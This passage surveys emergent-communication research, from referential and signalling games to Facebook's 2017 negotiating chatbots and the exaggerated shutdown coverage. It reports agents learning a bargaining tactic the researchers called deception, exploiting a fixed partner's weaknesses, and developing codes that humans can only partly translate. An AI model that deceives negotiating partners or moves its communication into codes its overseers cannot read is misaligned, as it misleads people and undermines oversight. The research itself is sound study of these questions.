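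The evidence on compositionality is less clear. The researchers measured it by checking whether similar situations produced similar messages. Among agents trained only with others, the score rose as the group grew from two to about six, then levelled off. But the highest score came from a pair that also practised with copies of themselves, and the researchers warn that this pair's code may not work with new partners.

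In a second game, the agents had to act in the right order and could exchange messages only when they stood on neighbouring squares. Items appeared at one of six possible times. A simple statistical model trained on the messages could infer when and where the items had appeared better than chance. When they exchanged messages, the agents could not both see what they were communicating about, which is why the researchers call this displacement. Agents would have no reason to encode times in a task where order did not matter.

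Without messages, the foragers relied on watching each other, as the agents among the landmarks had done. In a hard version of the first game, where both agents saw high-scoring items, they succeeded 85 per cent of the time with messages and 40 per cent without. When agents without messages could see each other, they succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

### Bargaining with free messages

The agents in these worlds all gained or lost together. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, studied agents with different interests. Two agents had to divide a set of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent valued each type of item from 0 to 10, and neither could see the other's values. They took turns making offers until one accepted. If time ran out first, neither got anything. The researchers varied the time limit because,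 with a fixed one, an agent could wait for the last turn and make a greedy offer, leaving the other to accept it or get nothing.

The agents could communicate through one or both of two channels. One showed the sender's offer, which bound the sender if the other agent accepted. The other carried strings of symbols with no set meaning. Sending these carried no penalty and didn't commit the sender to anything, so a sender could use them to mislead. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

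Agents rewarded only for their own share learned to bargain with visible offers but not with the free symbols. With visible offers, they opened with high demands and then lowered them, and each ended up with more than half of what it could have had. With only the symbols, a pair obtained 75 per cent of the best joint result, about the same as the 77 per cent it got with no communication. Most messages repeated one symbol, whatever the agents were bargaining over.

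Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, easily stops being informative when agents are trained for individual reward. Suppose a symbol comes to mean "I value cherries most" and gets its sender more cherries. Training will then make the sender use it in every game, whatever its values are. The symbol no longer carries information, so the other agent does best to ignore it. Game theorists showed in the 1980s that free messages stop being informative once the interests of sender and receiver diverge enough.

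Cao and colleagues then rewarded both agents for their joint total. With the free symbols, the agents reached 99 per cent of the maximum, up from 95 per cent without communication. The gain is small because cooperative agents already do well with simple habits, such as one agent taking everything it values at all. A separate network that read the messages correctly guessed 81 per cent of the second agent's hidden values, compared with 20 per cent from a blank transcript. It correctly guessed only 26 per cent of the first agent's. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although nobody had assigned those roles.

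Given these results, premise 3 depends on the agents' incentives. A code may be possible and benefit the pair, yet be unstable if each agent gains from abusing it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports a similar failure among self-interested agents in other games. But the agents in Cao and colleagues' 2018 study had no memory of earlier games, so lying could not damage their reputations, and Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated play would help.

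A conflict of interest may also hinder agents more when they are inventing a code than when they are using an existing one. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over limited supplies. When they competed, pairs that could talk first achieved 63.2 per cent of the best joint result, compared with 18.0 per cent for pairs that could not. The game is different, but these agents did not have to work out what the words meant while deciding whether to trust them.

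### Messages that the receiver ignores

An agent may ignore the messages it receives, so messages that fit the situation don't prove that agents are communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore distinguish positive signalling, in which a sender's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

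Suppose two delivery robots handle 100 parcels, half of them fragile. The first robot sends A for 45 of the 50 fragile parcels and for 5 of the sturdy ones, and B for the rest. The second robot has a camera that shows it which parcels are fragile, and it drives slowly with every fragile one. It therefore drives slowly after 45 of the 50 A's and only 5 of the 50 B's, so it seems to be following the first robot's instructions even though it can see which parcels are fragile without them.

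To find out whether it listens, an experimenter can replace each message with a random one:

| | Original messages | Random messages, receiver ignores them | Random messages, receiver obeys them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow after A | 45 of 50 | about 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Slow after B | 5 of 50 | about 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Only the swap can distinguish between the two explanations, because it breaks the link between the message and the parcel. The original messages would look just as convincing if no agent used them.

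Lowe and colleagues found real agents that failed such a test. In each round, two agents saw new payoffs for a simple game, exchanged symbols and then chose their actions. The agents scored 0.202 in the smallest game on a measure of how much a message reveals about the sender's next action, while random messages score almost zero. The researchers then trained agents while replacing each message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages still scored 0.198, although they could not have influenced the other agent. In ordinary training, too, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and in 99.9 per cent of the largest.

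This happened because each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. By the last of these layers, the network had sorted situations by which action to take, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for messages, the score dropped to 0.028. The agents also had little to gain from listening, because both could see the payoffs, which already made the other's choice fairly predictable.

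To test whether communication helps, Lowe and colleagues recommend training another group of agents without the channel from the start. Switching the channel off after training is less reliable, because networks often fail on unfamiliar input even when the input it replaced contained nothing useful. The foragers pass the recommended test, succeeding 85 per cent of the time with the channel and 40 per cent without it. The evidence for displacement is weaker, because recovering times and places from messages shows only that the agents signal this information, not that they use it.

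Later researchers have more often checked whether agents respond to the messages they receive. In the hunting game of *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), after one agent found the prey and sent a message, a blind agent turned round and headed for the prey on the next step. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) applies a similar check to language models that send each other numbers. The models' decisions varied with numbers from other agents but not with random numbers presented in the same way.

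### How much the designers supplied

Premise 2 holds in only some of these worlds. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, varied how much simulated robots could learn from each other's movements. One robot knew which of four possible targets was right and could send two bits per decision, just enough to identify it. When two humanoids carried an object by fixed handles, they succeeded practically every time without messages, because each could feel where the other was going. A drone and a ground vehicle, which had no physical contact, needed a learned code, which worked in 98 per cent of trials.

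Premise 3 failed in the case between these extremes, in which two robot arms held one object and the target was hidden from one arm. With a code designed by the researchers, the arms succeeded 94 per cent of the time. Agents that learned their own code, trained with gradients passed through the channel, succeeded 56 per cent of the time, not reliably better than the 49 per cent for silent agents. Agents that learned by trial and error did somewhat better, at 69 per cent. The networks could use a good code but could not find one from a random start. When Chauhan and Bera started them with a receiver that had learned the designed code, they reached 86 per cent.

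Designers have often closed this gap themselves by using copies of one network, sending gradients from receiver to sender and adding noise to the channel. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a term to the training objective that directly encourages agents to signal. Such help makes premise 3 true in the laboratory, but we can learn little from it about agents that nobody has set up to communicate. The agents in the landmark world developed a new language, but not spontaneously. They were rewarded for popular symbols and predictable goals as well as for success at the task, which weakens premise 1.

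The foragers are better evidence for the argument. They had separate networks and no reward for the form of their messages, and they still developed codes that improved their results. But their designers chose tasks that required shared information, and the agents developed a common code only when they had a third partner or practised with copies of themselves. Codes from separate training runs are likely to be incompatible. Chauhan and Bera's drones and vehicles succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the partners they had trained with, but only 14 per cent with partners from other runs.

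## Agents that learn to name objects for each other

Agents in simulated worlds could often manage without messages, because they could watch, follow or push each other. In a referential game, the receiver must pick out the object that the sender saw, using only the sender's message. Researchers can compare every message with the object that prompted it. Language models have since played the same game with each other and with people, but the agents in this section are small networks that start with no language.

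### One round of the game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set the pattern for many later experiments. They used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, with 100 photographs of each. A round has four steps:

1. The program picks two kinds of object at random, takes a photograph of each and makes one of them the target. An existing image-recognition network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, which is all the agents get.
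2. The sender receives both lists, with the target always first. Its network scores every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one symbol. At the start, none of the symbols means anything.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two pictures, in random order. Its network turns the symbol and each picture into lists of 50 numbers, then measures how well the symbol's list matches each picture's. The better the match, the more likely the receiver is to choose that picture.
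4. If the receiver chooses the target, both agents score one point, and otherwise they score nothing. After a success, training adjusts the sender's weights to make that symbol more likely in similar situations, and the receiver's weights to make that choice more likely.

The agents share no weights and learn only from the score, so their training is close to the urn procedure. After 50,000 training steps, they succeeded in 99 or 100 per cent of rounds in every version of the game.

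The number of symbols they used depended on how the researchers had built the sender. A sender that compared the two pictures feature by feature used between 10 and 58 symbols. A more general design used only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object and still succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

Lazaridou and colleagues thought that the two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things, but that cannot fully explain the receiver's 99 per cent accuracy. If half the kinds were living, a pair would contain one living and one non-living thing only half the time. The receiver would have to guess on the other pairs, so it would be right only 75 per cent of the time overall. For the receiver to reach 99 per cent, the sender's choice of symbol must also have depended on the other picture. For instance, one symbol could mean "the darker picture" and the other "the lighter picture", which would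 work for almost any pair without naming any object.

The symbols in the larger vocabularies looked more like words. The researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 human categories, such as weapons and mammals. In the best case, 46 per cent of objects belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with 19 per cent if symbols were assigned at random. To encourage more general meanings, the researchers showed the two agents different photographs of the same kind of object. The sender might see a chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Success rates stayed between 92 and 100 per cent, but the match with human categories improved only slightly.

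They also tried to tie the symbols to English. In half its training rounds, the sender had to label pictures with one of 100 English nouns, each matched to a symbol in the game. The agents still reached full success in the game. When the target was something the sender had learned to label, it sent the correct noun 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance.

In a follow-up, the agents played with new pictures, most of which showed none of the 100 labelled things. People who saw two pictures and the sender's word picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sender chose "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair understood. The labelling task tied the sender's symbols to English without reducing success in the game, but the tie was weak. More than half the time, the sender used some other symbol for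 an object whose English name it had learned.

### Codes that work on random noise

*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), a pilot for this work, had warned that agents could succeed without giving symbols the kinds of meanings that words have. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested this by rebuilding the game and replacing the photographs with random numbers, which contained no dogs, chairs or anything else to name. Chance was 50 per cent, but agents trained on identical photographs still succeeded on these inputs 95 per cent of the time, and agents trained on different photographs of the same objects did so 87 per cent of the time.

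When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The sender was therefore comparing the two images, as in the code for "darker" and "lighter". A person with a light meter could compare noise images this way without knowing what either one showed.

Training had also changed which pictures the networks treated as similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the original image network to −0.27 in the sender's network. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98), but both correlated much less with the original network's (0.33). Two agents can therefore communicate very well while grouping things in a way no person would.

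The agents' success on noise shows that they could win without any connection between their symbols and human categories. It doesn't prove that this connection was absent when they saw real photographs, and the match that Lazaridou and colleagues measured was better than chance.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explain why the game allows this. They compare picking the target from several candidates with reconstructing it from the message alone. Suppose four stones weigh 1, 2, 9 and 10 kilograms, and the sender has only two symbols, A and B:

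| Code | A means | B means | Receiver picks one of two stones | Receiver estimates the weight (average squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 or 2 kg | 9 or 10 kg | right 5 times in 6 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 1 or 10 kg | 2 or 9 kg | right 5 times in 6 | 16.25 |

There are six possible pairs of stones. Under either code, the stones in four pairs have different symbols, so the receiver is always right, and the stones in the other two share a symbol, so it has to guess. The codes are therefore equally good for picking a stone. But a receiver that has to estimate the weight does best to answer with the average weight of the stones that share the symbol. With the sorted code, this is 1.5 or 9.5 kilograms, which is always close to the true weight. With the mixed code, it is 5.5 kilograms for both symbols, so the message doesn't help.

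Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than inputs picked at random. They prove, under mild assumptions, that every optimal code for reconstruction has this property. An optimal code for picking the target may lack it, since even randomly assigned messages can be optimal. The proof assumes the receiver can learn any rule, however complicated, whereas a real network may more easily learn to treat similar pictures alike. Still, a high score in the usual referential game is little evidence of what the symbols mean.

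### When codes have parts

A code whose symbols have clear meanings may still be only a memorized list. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* tests this in a question-and-answer game, using objects that the agents did not see during training. The game has 64 objects in all, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. The answerer sees the object, and the questioner knows which two properties to find out. Each sends one symbol per turn for two turns, and then the questioner guesses both properties.

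The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and restricted them more tightly in each version:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering agent's memory | Both properties right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | erased between turns | 74.4% | 94.9% |

All three pairs were right every time on the training objects. The agents with 64 symbols used the list of whole objects described earlier, which had no entry for a new object.

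The agents developed a code in which the two answers had meaning only together, although three question symbols and twelve answer symbols seem ideal for a structured code with one question for each property and one answer for each value. The questioner used its first symbol to tell its partner which two properties it needed, and the two answers together identified one of the 4 × 4 = 16 possible combinations. The agents had no agreed way to express a combination that was missing from the training objects.

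Erasing the answering agent's memory prevented this, because the agent could no longer tell the first turn from the second, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner learned to use Y to ask for shape, X for colour and Z for style. The answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X, so the agents described a blue triangle with Y, 1, X, 1. This code has parts and can describe new objects, but the agents developed it only after the researchers had removed the alternatives one by one.

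The test was small, since 20 per cent of 64 objects is only about 13. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues argued that so few objects make memorising too easy. They gave the sender objects with two to four properties and up to 100 values for each, then asked the receiver to reconstruct every property. They held back a tenth of the combinations for testing. When there were enough combinations, the agents described new ones almost perfectly, without any restriction on memory. The improvement remained when the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed, so it came from the variety of the objects.

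But the codes that worked on new objects were not necessarily compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues used three measures of compositionality, including one for whether each position in a message describes a single property, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. They compared each measure with success on new objects in 141 versions of the game. Only four versions showed a significant correlation for any measure, roughly what chance would produce at the threshold they used. In one version, codes that were more than 98 per cent accurate on new objects scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 on the position measure, where 1 is perfect.

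One of the more orderly codes used three symbols to describe objects with two properties, each with 100 values, although two symbols would have been enough. The third symbol mostly conveyed the first property, and the second symbol mostly conveyed the second property. When the researchers scrambled the other positions, the receiver could still identify the first property from the third symbol 89 per cent of the time, and the second property from the second symbol 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but it settled the remaining doubtful cases for both properties. Context plays a similar role in English when it shows which kind of "bank" a speaker means.

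This result complicates the test for a language, because these agents could express new messages even though nobody could find the parts in many of their codes. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that variation in the codes hides their structure from the usual measures. Someone who writes "sofa" one day and "couch" the next is still using English grammar, but a program that checks for one word per meaning will give that person a lower score. The paper also finds that regularity and success on new objects are strongly related early in training. The relationship disappears once the code is regular enough to work reliably, which may be why measurements of finished codes don't show it.

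Philosophers disagree about the simpler signalling games too. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, argues that receivers in the standard models don't learn compositional signalling, even when they seem to. By changing how receivers learn, he builds models in which they do. Successful communication in such games therefore doesn't by itself show that the signalling is compositional.

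Compositional codes did have one clear advantage in the 2020 experiments, which was that new receivers learned them faster. Chaabouni and colleagues kept 30 trained senders and paired each with new receivers that had to learn its code. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was as high as 0.87. As in Kirby's experiments with people, structure matters most when newcomers have to learn the code.

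### Why frequent messages became longer

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that neural networks used longer messages for more frequent inputs, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation. The sender network had to identify one of 1,000 inputs with a message of up to 30 symbols. As with words in a language, some inputs were much more frequent than others. The most common came up in 13 per cent of rounds, a thousand times as often as the rarest.

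The agents succeeded, but nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs had the longest ones. The following averages count each message as often as it occurs, for an alphabet of 40 symbols or, in English, for the 1,000 commonest words:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Agents with no penalty for length | 29.4 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
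| English | 3.7 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

The preference for long messages came from the receivers. Untrained senders didn't show it, but when the researchers fed different kinds of messages to untrained receivers, the long ones that trained senders had produced put the receivers' networks in the most distinct states, which made those messages easier to tell apart. Longer messages made learning easier, and the agents were not penalized for length.

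A penalty for each symbol reversed the pattern, giving frequent inputs shorter messages. It also slowed learning and caused more runs to fail. When the penalty was too large, the agents learned no working code. In the earlier formula, λ had to be above zero for short codes to develop, but low enough for the agents to find a working code first.

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, tested which symbols in the long messages mattered by replacing one at a time with a random one. The average message had 29.6 symbols when every input counted equally, but only about 3.3 of them (11 per cent) affected the receiver's answer. Almost all of these came at the end, after a long stretch of padding. The useful parts of the messages did follow Zipf's law.

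The researchers then changed both agents. They made the sender "lazy" by penalising it for each symbol it sent. The penalty grew as the agents improved, so they could find a working code before they had to shorten it. It was accuracy⁴⁵ ÷ 10, or about 0.001 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.064 at 99 per cent. The "impatient" receiver had to guess after every symbol, and its training counted all these guesses, so it did better if the useful information came first.

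Together, these changes reduced the average length to 5.5 symbols, about the same as in the four human languages that Rita and colleagues used for comparison. Neither change was enough alone. With only the lazy sender, the important symbols stayed at the end, so shortening a message removed them, accuracy fell, and the penalty almost disappeared. With only the impatient receiver, frequent inputs had shorter messages than rare ones, but most messages still had around 20 symbols.

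An impatient receiver is not always needed to shorten messages, since the 2019 experiment did so by penalising only the sender. The results may differ because the 2019 penalty stayed the same when accuracy fell. Both experiments support Galke and Raviv's point that long messages take a network no effort.

### Larger groups

A pair of agents may develop an odd code because nobody else has to understand it. In experiments with people, larger groups have produced simpler and more consistent languages. But simply adding more networks to a group does not reliably have this effect, according to *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022).

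Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, found that it matters whether agents both send and receive. In one game, agents had to identify one face out of ten using a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In some groups of ten agents, half always sent and half always received, while in others every agent did both and receivers also learned to imitate the senders' choices.

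Once both kinds of group had reached 95 per cent success, the researchers checked how often two agents used the same symbol for the same scene. Agents that did both jobs agreed 74 per cent of the time, but senders with a fixed role agreed only 16 per cent. Each of these senders had its own code, and the receivers had learned them all. Groups with fixed roles also needed about 20 million rounds, while the others needed 500,000.

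Imitation explains only part of this. Without it, agents that both sent and received messages still agreed 68 per cent of the time after longer training, while agents with fixed roles agreed about 14 per cent. An agent that will later send messages benefits from remembering which ones worked. The foragers that practised with copies of themselves similarly benefited from using and understanding the same code.

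The method also worked in much larger groups. In an easier picture game, 1,000 agents reached 96 per cent success and 92 per cent agreement. No central controller chose the code, and each agent learned only from its own rounds. Newcomers also learned more widely shared codes faster. They needed fewer than 5,000 rounds to learn the most uniform codes and about 10,000 to learn codes that had developed without imitation.

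The symbols for faces had some connection with human descriptions. One tended to go with smiling, young and blond people, and another with older, grey-haired men. This is more meaning than the noise experiment might lead us to expect, but each symbol covered a bundle of features rather than a single concept. The researchers also designed the sender to look for a symbol that fitted the target better than it fitted the other faces. When they removed that comparison, success fell from 97 to 38 per cent. Every message was a single symbol, so these groups developed conventions but not a language.

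### Translating the codes into English

People may still be able to translate a code that has no obvious parts and whose symbols do not match familiar concepts. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* tried to translate messages in which one agent described a photograph to another, using six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The second agent had to pick the photograph out of ten and was right 71 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how similar the pictures were.

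The translation program had no examples of messages paired with English translations, so it started with general knowledge of English, then trained on a large collection of the agents' messages and a separate collection of captions for everyday photographs. It learned partly by translating text into the other language and back, then comparing the result with the original. A person could in theory approach an unknown script the same way, by looking for patterns that resemble those in a known language.

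The researchers compared the translations with captions that people had written for the same pictures, using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. Translations of the agents' codes scored between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the version of the game, while those of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.65, although the program had fewer of them to learn from.

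These scores are low, and the comparison with Chinese does not mean that the agents' codes are easier to read than Chinese, because a competent human reader of Chinese would do far better than this program. The translations usually captured the main subject of a picture but missed or invented details, and one added a mouse that wasn't there. A program trained on many captions can also earn some points by writing a plausible one. On another measure, which compares the text directly with the picture, the translations scored at most 0.19, compared with 0.15 for messages from untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. Even the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents' messages and real captions.

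So these codes are partly opaque. Someone with enough messages, and some idea of what they are about, can recover the general subject but not reliable details. That may be enough to tell that two machines are discussing giraffes, but not to check exactly what they agreed to do. The researchers also conclude that each training run developed its own code, because the pictures whose messages translated well in one run were not consistently the ones that translated well in another. A translator would therefore have to start again with each new run.

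The similarity of the pictures also affected translation. The highest BLEU score came from a game in which the other pictures belonged to different categories from the target. When all ten showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes, the game was harder, but the agents used fewer of the available symbols. The researchers suspect that the agents relied on details such as the camera angle or the background.

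### What the game rewards

Premise 2, that some other code does at least as well as human language, is easy to satisfy in these games. Any code that lets the receiver find the target gets the full score, whether it names animals, compares brightness or includes 26 useless symbols in every message, so the agents had no incentive to make their codes short or easy to analyse. Short codes appeared only when researchers penalised length, and the clearest structure in the question game appeared only when the vocabulary was small and an agent lost its memory. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* lists other influences that favour structure, including how researchers present the objects and whether agents simulate how a partner would understand them.

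Premise 3, that learning can find such a code, holds often but not always. Bouchacourt and Baroni ran the game with different photographs 100 times, and only 19 runs reached 80 per cent success. In the 2019 study of message length, the versions that worked well enough to analyse succeeded in an average of 25 runs out of 48. Chaabouni and colleagues could not train Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to play their 2020 game successfully from random weights. Such failures may matter less for language models, which have already learned English.

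## Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

Unlike the small networks in the signalling and naming games, which started with no language, Facebook's chatbots first learned English. Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and three colleagues trained them to imitate people, then rewarded them for good deals. In some early runs their English deteriorated, and within weeks newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down machines with a secret language. *Deal or No Deal?*, the paper behind the story, mentions the deterioration in one sentence.

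### Dividing books, hats and balls

In each game, two players exchanged messages to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had a private value for each kind of item, and all the items together were worth 10 points to each player. Some items had value to both players, so they could not both score 10. At the end, each player separately recorded the division they had agreed on. If the two records differed, both scored zero. They also scored zero if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

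One game between a trained agent and a person ended like this:

| Item | Number | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the person | Who got them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 | person |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 | agent |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 | person |

The agent scored 2 × 5 = 10, and the person scored (4 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 6. The agent had opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. Giving up the books looked like a concession, but they were worth nothing to the agent. If the person had insisted on one hat, the agent would have scored 5 and the person 8. The researchers found many cases of this tactic, which nobody had programmed, and called it deception.

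### Imitation, practice and planning

The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues by paying people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game with each other. The pairs agreed in 80.1 per cent of the dialogues, and players averaged 6.0 points.

A network then learned to imitate these dialogues by predicting each next word from the player's values and the conversation so far. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

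Next, the network practised against a copy of itself for 4,086 conversations. After each conversation, training made the words the network had used more likely if its score was above its recent average, and less likely if it was below. After every four of these updates, the researchers made one update on the human dialogues.

The last technique, planning, changed how the agent chose its messages but not its weights. The agent drafted ten possible messages and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, writing both sides' words. It then sent the message with the best average result. Against people, the four versions scored as follows:

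| Version | Average score, agent and person | Average score when they agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 and 5.8 | 6.2 and 7.6 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 4.3 and 5.0 | 6.4 and 7.5 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 and 5.4 | 7.1 and 7.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 and 4.2 | 8.0 and 7.1 | 57.2% |

The version with both techniques got better deals than its human partners, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its overall average was slightly below that of plain imitation. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept rephrasing the same demand. The agent had practiced against the imitation model, an imperfect copy of a person that gave in more easily. Practice raised the agent's average against that model from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its average against people from 4.7 to 4.3.

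### Why two learners left English behind

The researchers updated only one of the two copies during practice. They kept the other as it was after imitation training because, they write, updating both "led to divergence from human language".

The paper does not describe how this happened, but the training method suggests an explanation. Suppose an agent that scores points for balls happens to write "i i i balls", and its partner happens to give it three. If both are learning, training makes the agent more likely to write the phrase and the partner more likely to respond by giving three balls. After enough repetitions, the phrase reliably gets the agent three balls from this partner, although no person ever used it. A partner that learned only from human dialogues and is no longer learning cannot adapt to the phrase. Its response is unpredictable, and the two agents may record different deals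 and score zero.

When both copies were learning, premises 1 and 4 of the argument for new codes held, because the reward depended only on the deal and nothing tied the pair to English. With one copy held fixed, premise 4 no longer held, because the learning copy had an anchor, a partner that could interpret only human dialogue. The fixed partner also weakened premise 1, since the learning copy now had to write something like English to earn the reward.

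The regular updates on human dialogues were a second safeguard against the agent drifting away from human language. Facebook's announcement credits them with preventing the agent "from developing its own language". The paper has no experiment that separates the effects of the two safeguards, but a later paper does. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of Facebook's program without the updates on human dialogues. People rated how human its behaviour seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it 3.8 after imitation and 1.7 after practice for points. A typical agent made an offer and then kept repeating one sentence, such as "i need the ball".

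That sentence is ordinary English, so using a fixed partner had partly worked. A partner that cannot learn won't help develop a new code, but the agent can still exploit its weaknesses. Facebook's agents did this too, even with both anchors. They sometimes began a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, and the researchers suspect that the agents had learned to use them to get an offer accepted. If so, "deal" had started to lose its meaning, although the agents' English was otherwise fluent.

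### Did "to me to me" mean anything?

The Atlantic published the famous exchange on 20 June 2017, according to Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. The exchange is not in the paper. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) has a version with four messages from an agent called Alice. Two begin "balls have zero", two begin "balls have a ball", and all four then repeat "to me" many times. The other agent, Bob, answers with lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", followed by a long row of full stops.

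Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, told Fast Company that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026), in Fortune, translates Bob's line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The translation includes the three i's after "can" but omits the two before it.

Alice's uses of "to me" don't fit a simple count of balls. Her two messages about "zero" contain the phrase eight times and then break off after another "to". Her two about "a ball" contain it seven times. Eight cannot be a number of balls, since no game in the paper had more than seven items. In these four messages the count also adds no information to the words before it, because it is always eight after "zero" and seven after "a ball".

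Another explanation is that the agents had no reason to stop, because the reward did not penalise length. Similar repetition occurred in a later experiment with translation programs, reported in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, where one message ended in "table table table table table table". The paper points out that the sender gained nothing by ending a message, so it tended to repeat the same word. In a version of that experiment by Lu and colleagues, messages ended in rows of full stops, much like Bob's.

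The Atlantic also reported that conversations like this one sometimes still led to successful deals, so the two agents must have had some way of arriving at the same division. But the useful information could have been in the words "balls", "zero" and "everything else", or the agents could have settled on a default division that needed few words.

To find out whether the repetitions carry information, an experimenter could take saved conversations, change only the number of repetitions and see how the other agent responds. If Bob records the same division whether he reads "to me" twice or eight times, the repetitions are padding. If each extra "to me" moves one more ball to Alice, they represent a number. The experimenter would also have to check that Alice varies the count with the goals she was given. A test of this kind on another network's long messages found that only about a tenth of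 the symbols mattered.

The paper reports no such test. Alice and Bob may have had a code, and some of the repetition may have been part of it, but a few published lines are not enough to establish either. There is also no evidence that they had a language.

### How the story became an emergency

The idea of a new language came from Facebook's announcement of 14 June 2017, which said that, when both copies of the chatbot were updated, "the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The Atlantic soon reported on what it called "a buried line" in the research, and the Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted its article. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* called the development "spontaneous" and probably the most "baffling and thrilling" one for the researchers, but added that it was not a sign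 that the singularity was imminent.

None of these early reports mentioned a shutdown. Snopes, a fact-checking site, traces how the story changed during July. On 14 July, Fast Company's design site published the exchange and an interview with Batra, who said "there was no reward to sticking to English language". Fast Company reported that the researchers had chosen to keep the bots to English because they wanted them to talk to people. The next day, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential threat. As other outlets repeated the Facebook story, they came to describe the decision to change the experiment as a decision to stop a dangerous machine.

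By the end of the month, headlines collected in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) included "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Batra replied on 31 July in a Facebook post, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", as Business Standard reported. He objected that reporters had confused changing an experiment's parameters with unplugging an AI, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. He also pointed out that agents inventing languages was an established research topic.

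Mike Lewis told Snopes that in some early experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations the bots used words in ways that people would not. "In some sense, they had a simple language", he wrote, though it was hard for people to understand. The team stopped those experiments and used known techniques to reward correct English. "There was no panic," Lewis added, "and the project hasn't been shut down."

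The newspapers were therefore right that the bots had stopped using ordinary English and that the researchers had ended those runs, but wrong about why the researchers ended them. The Register, which mocked the panic, made a smaller mistake when it wrote that Facebook had fixed "a software bug". According to Lewis, the program had worked as written, but the researchers had not rewarded the bots for using English. The messages were not secret, because the researchers could see every one, even if they could not interpret it.

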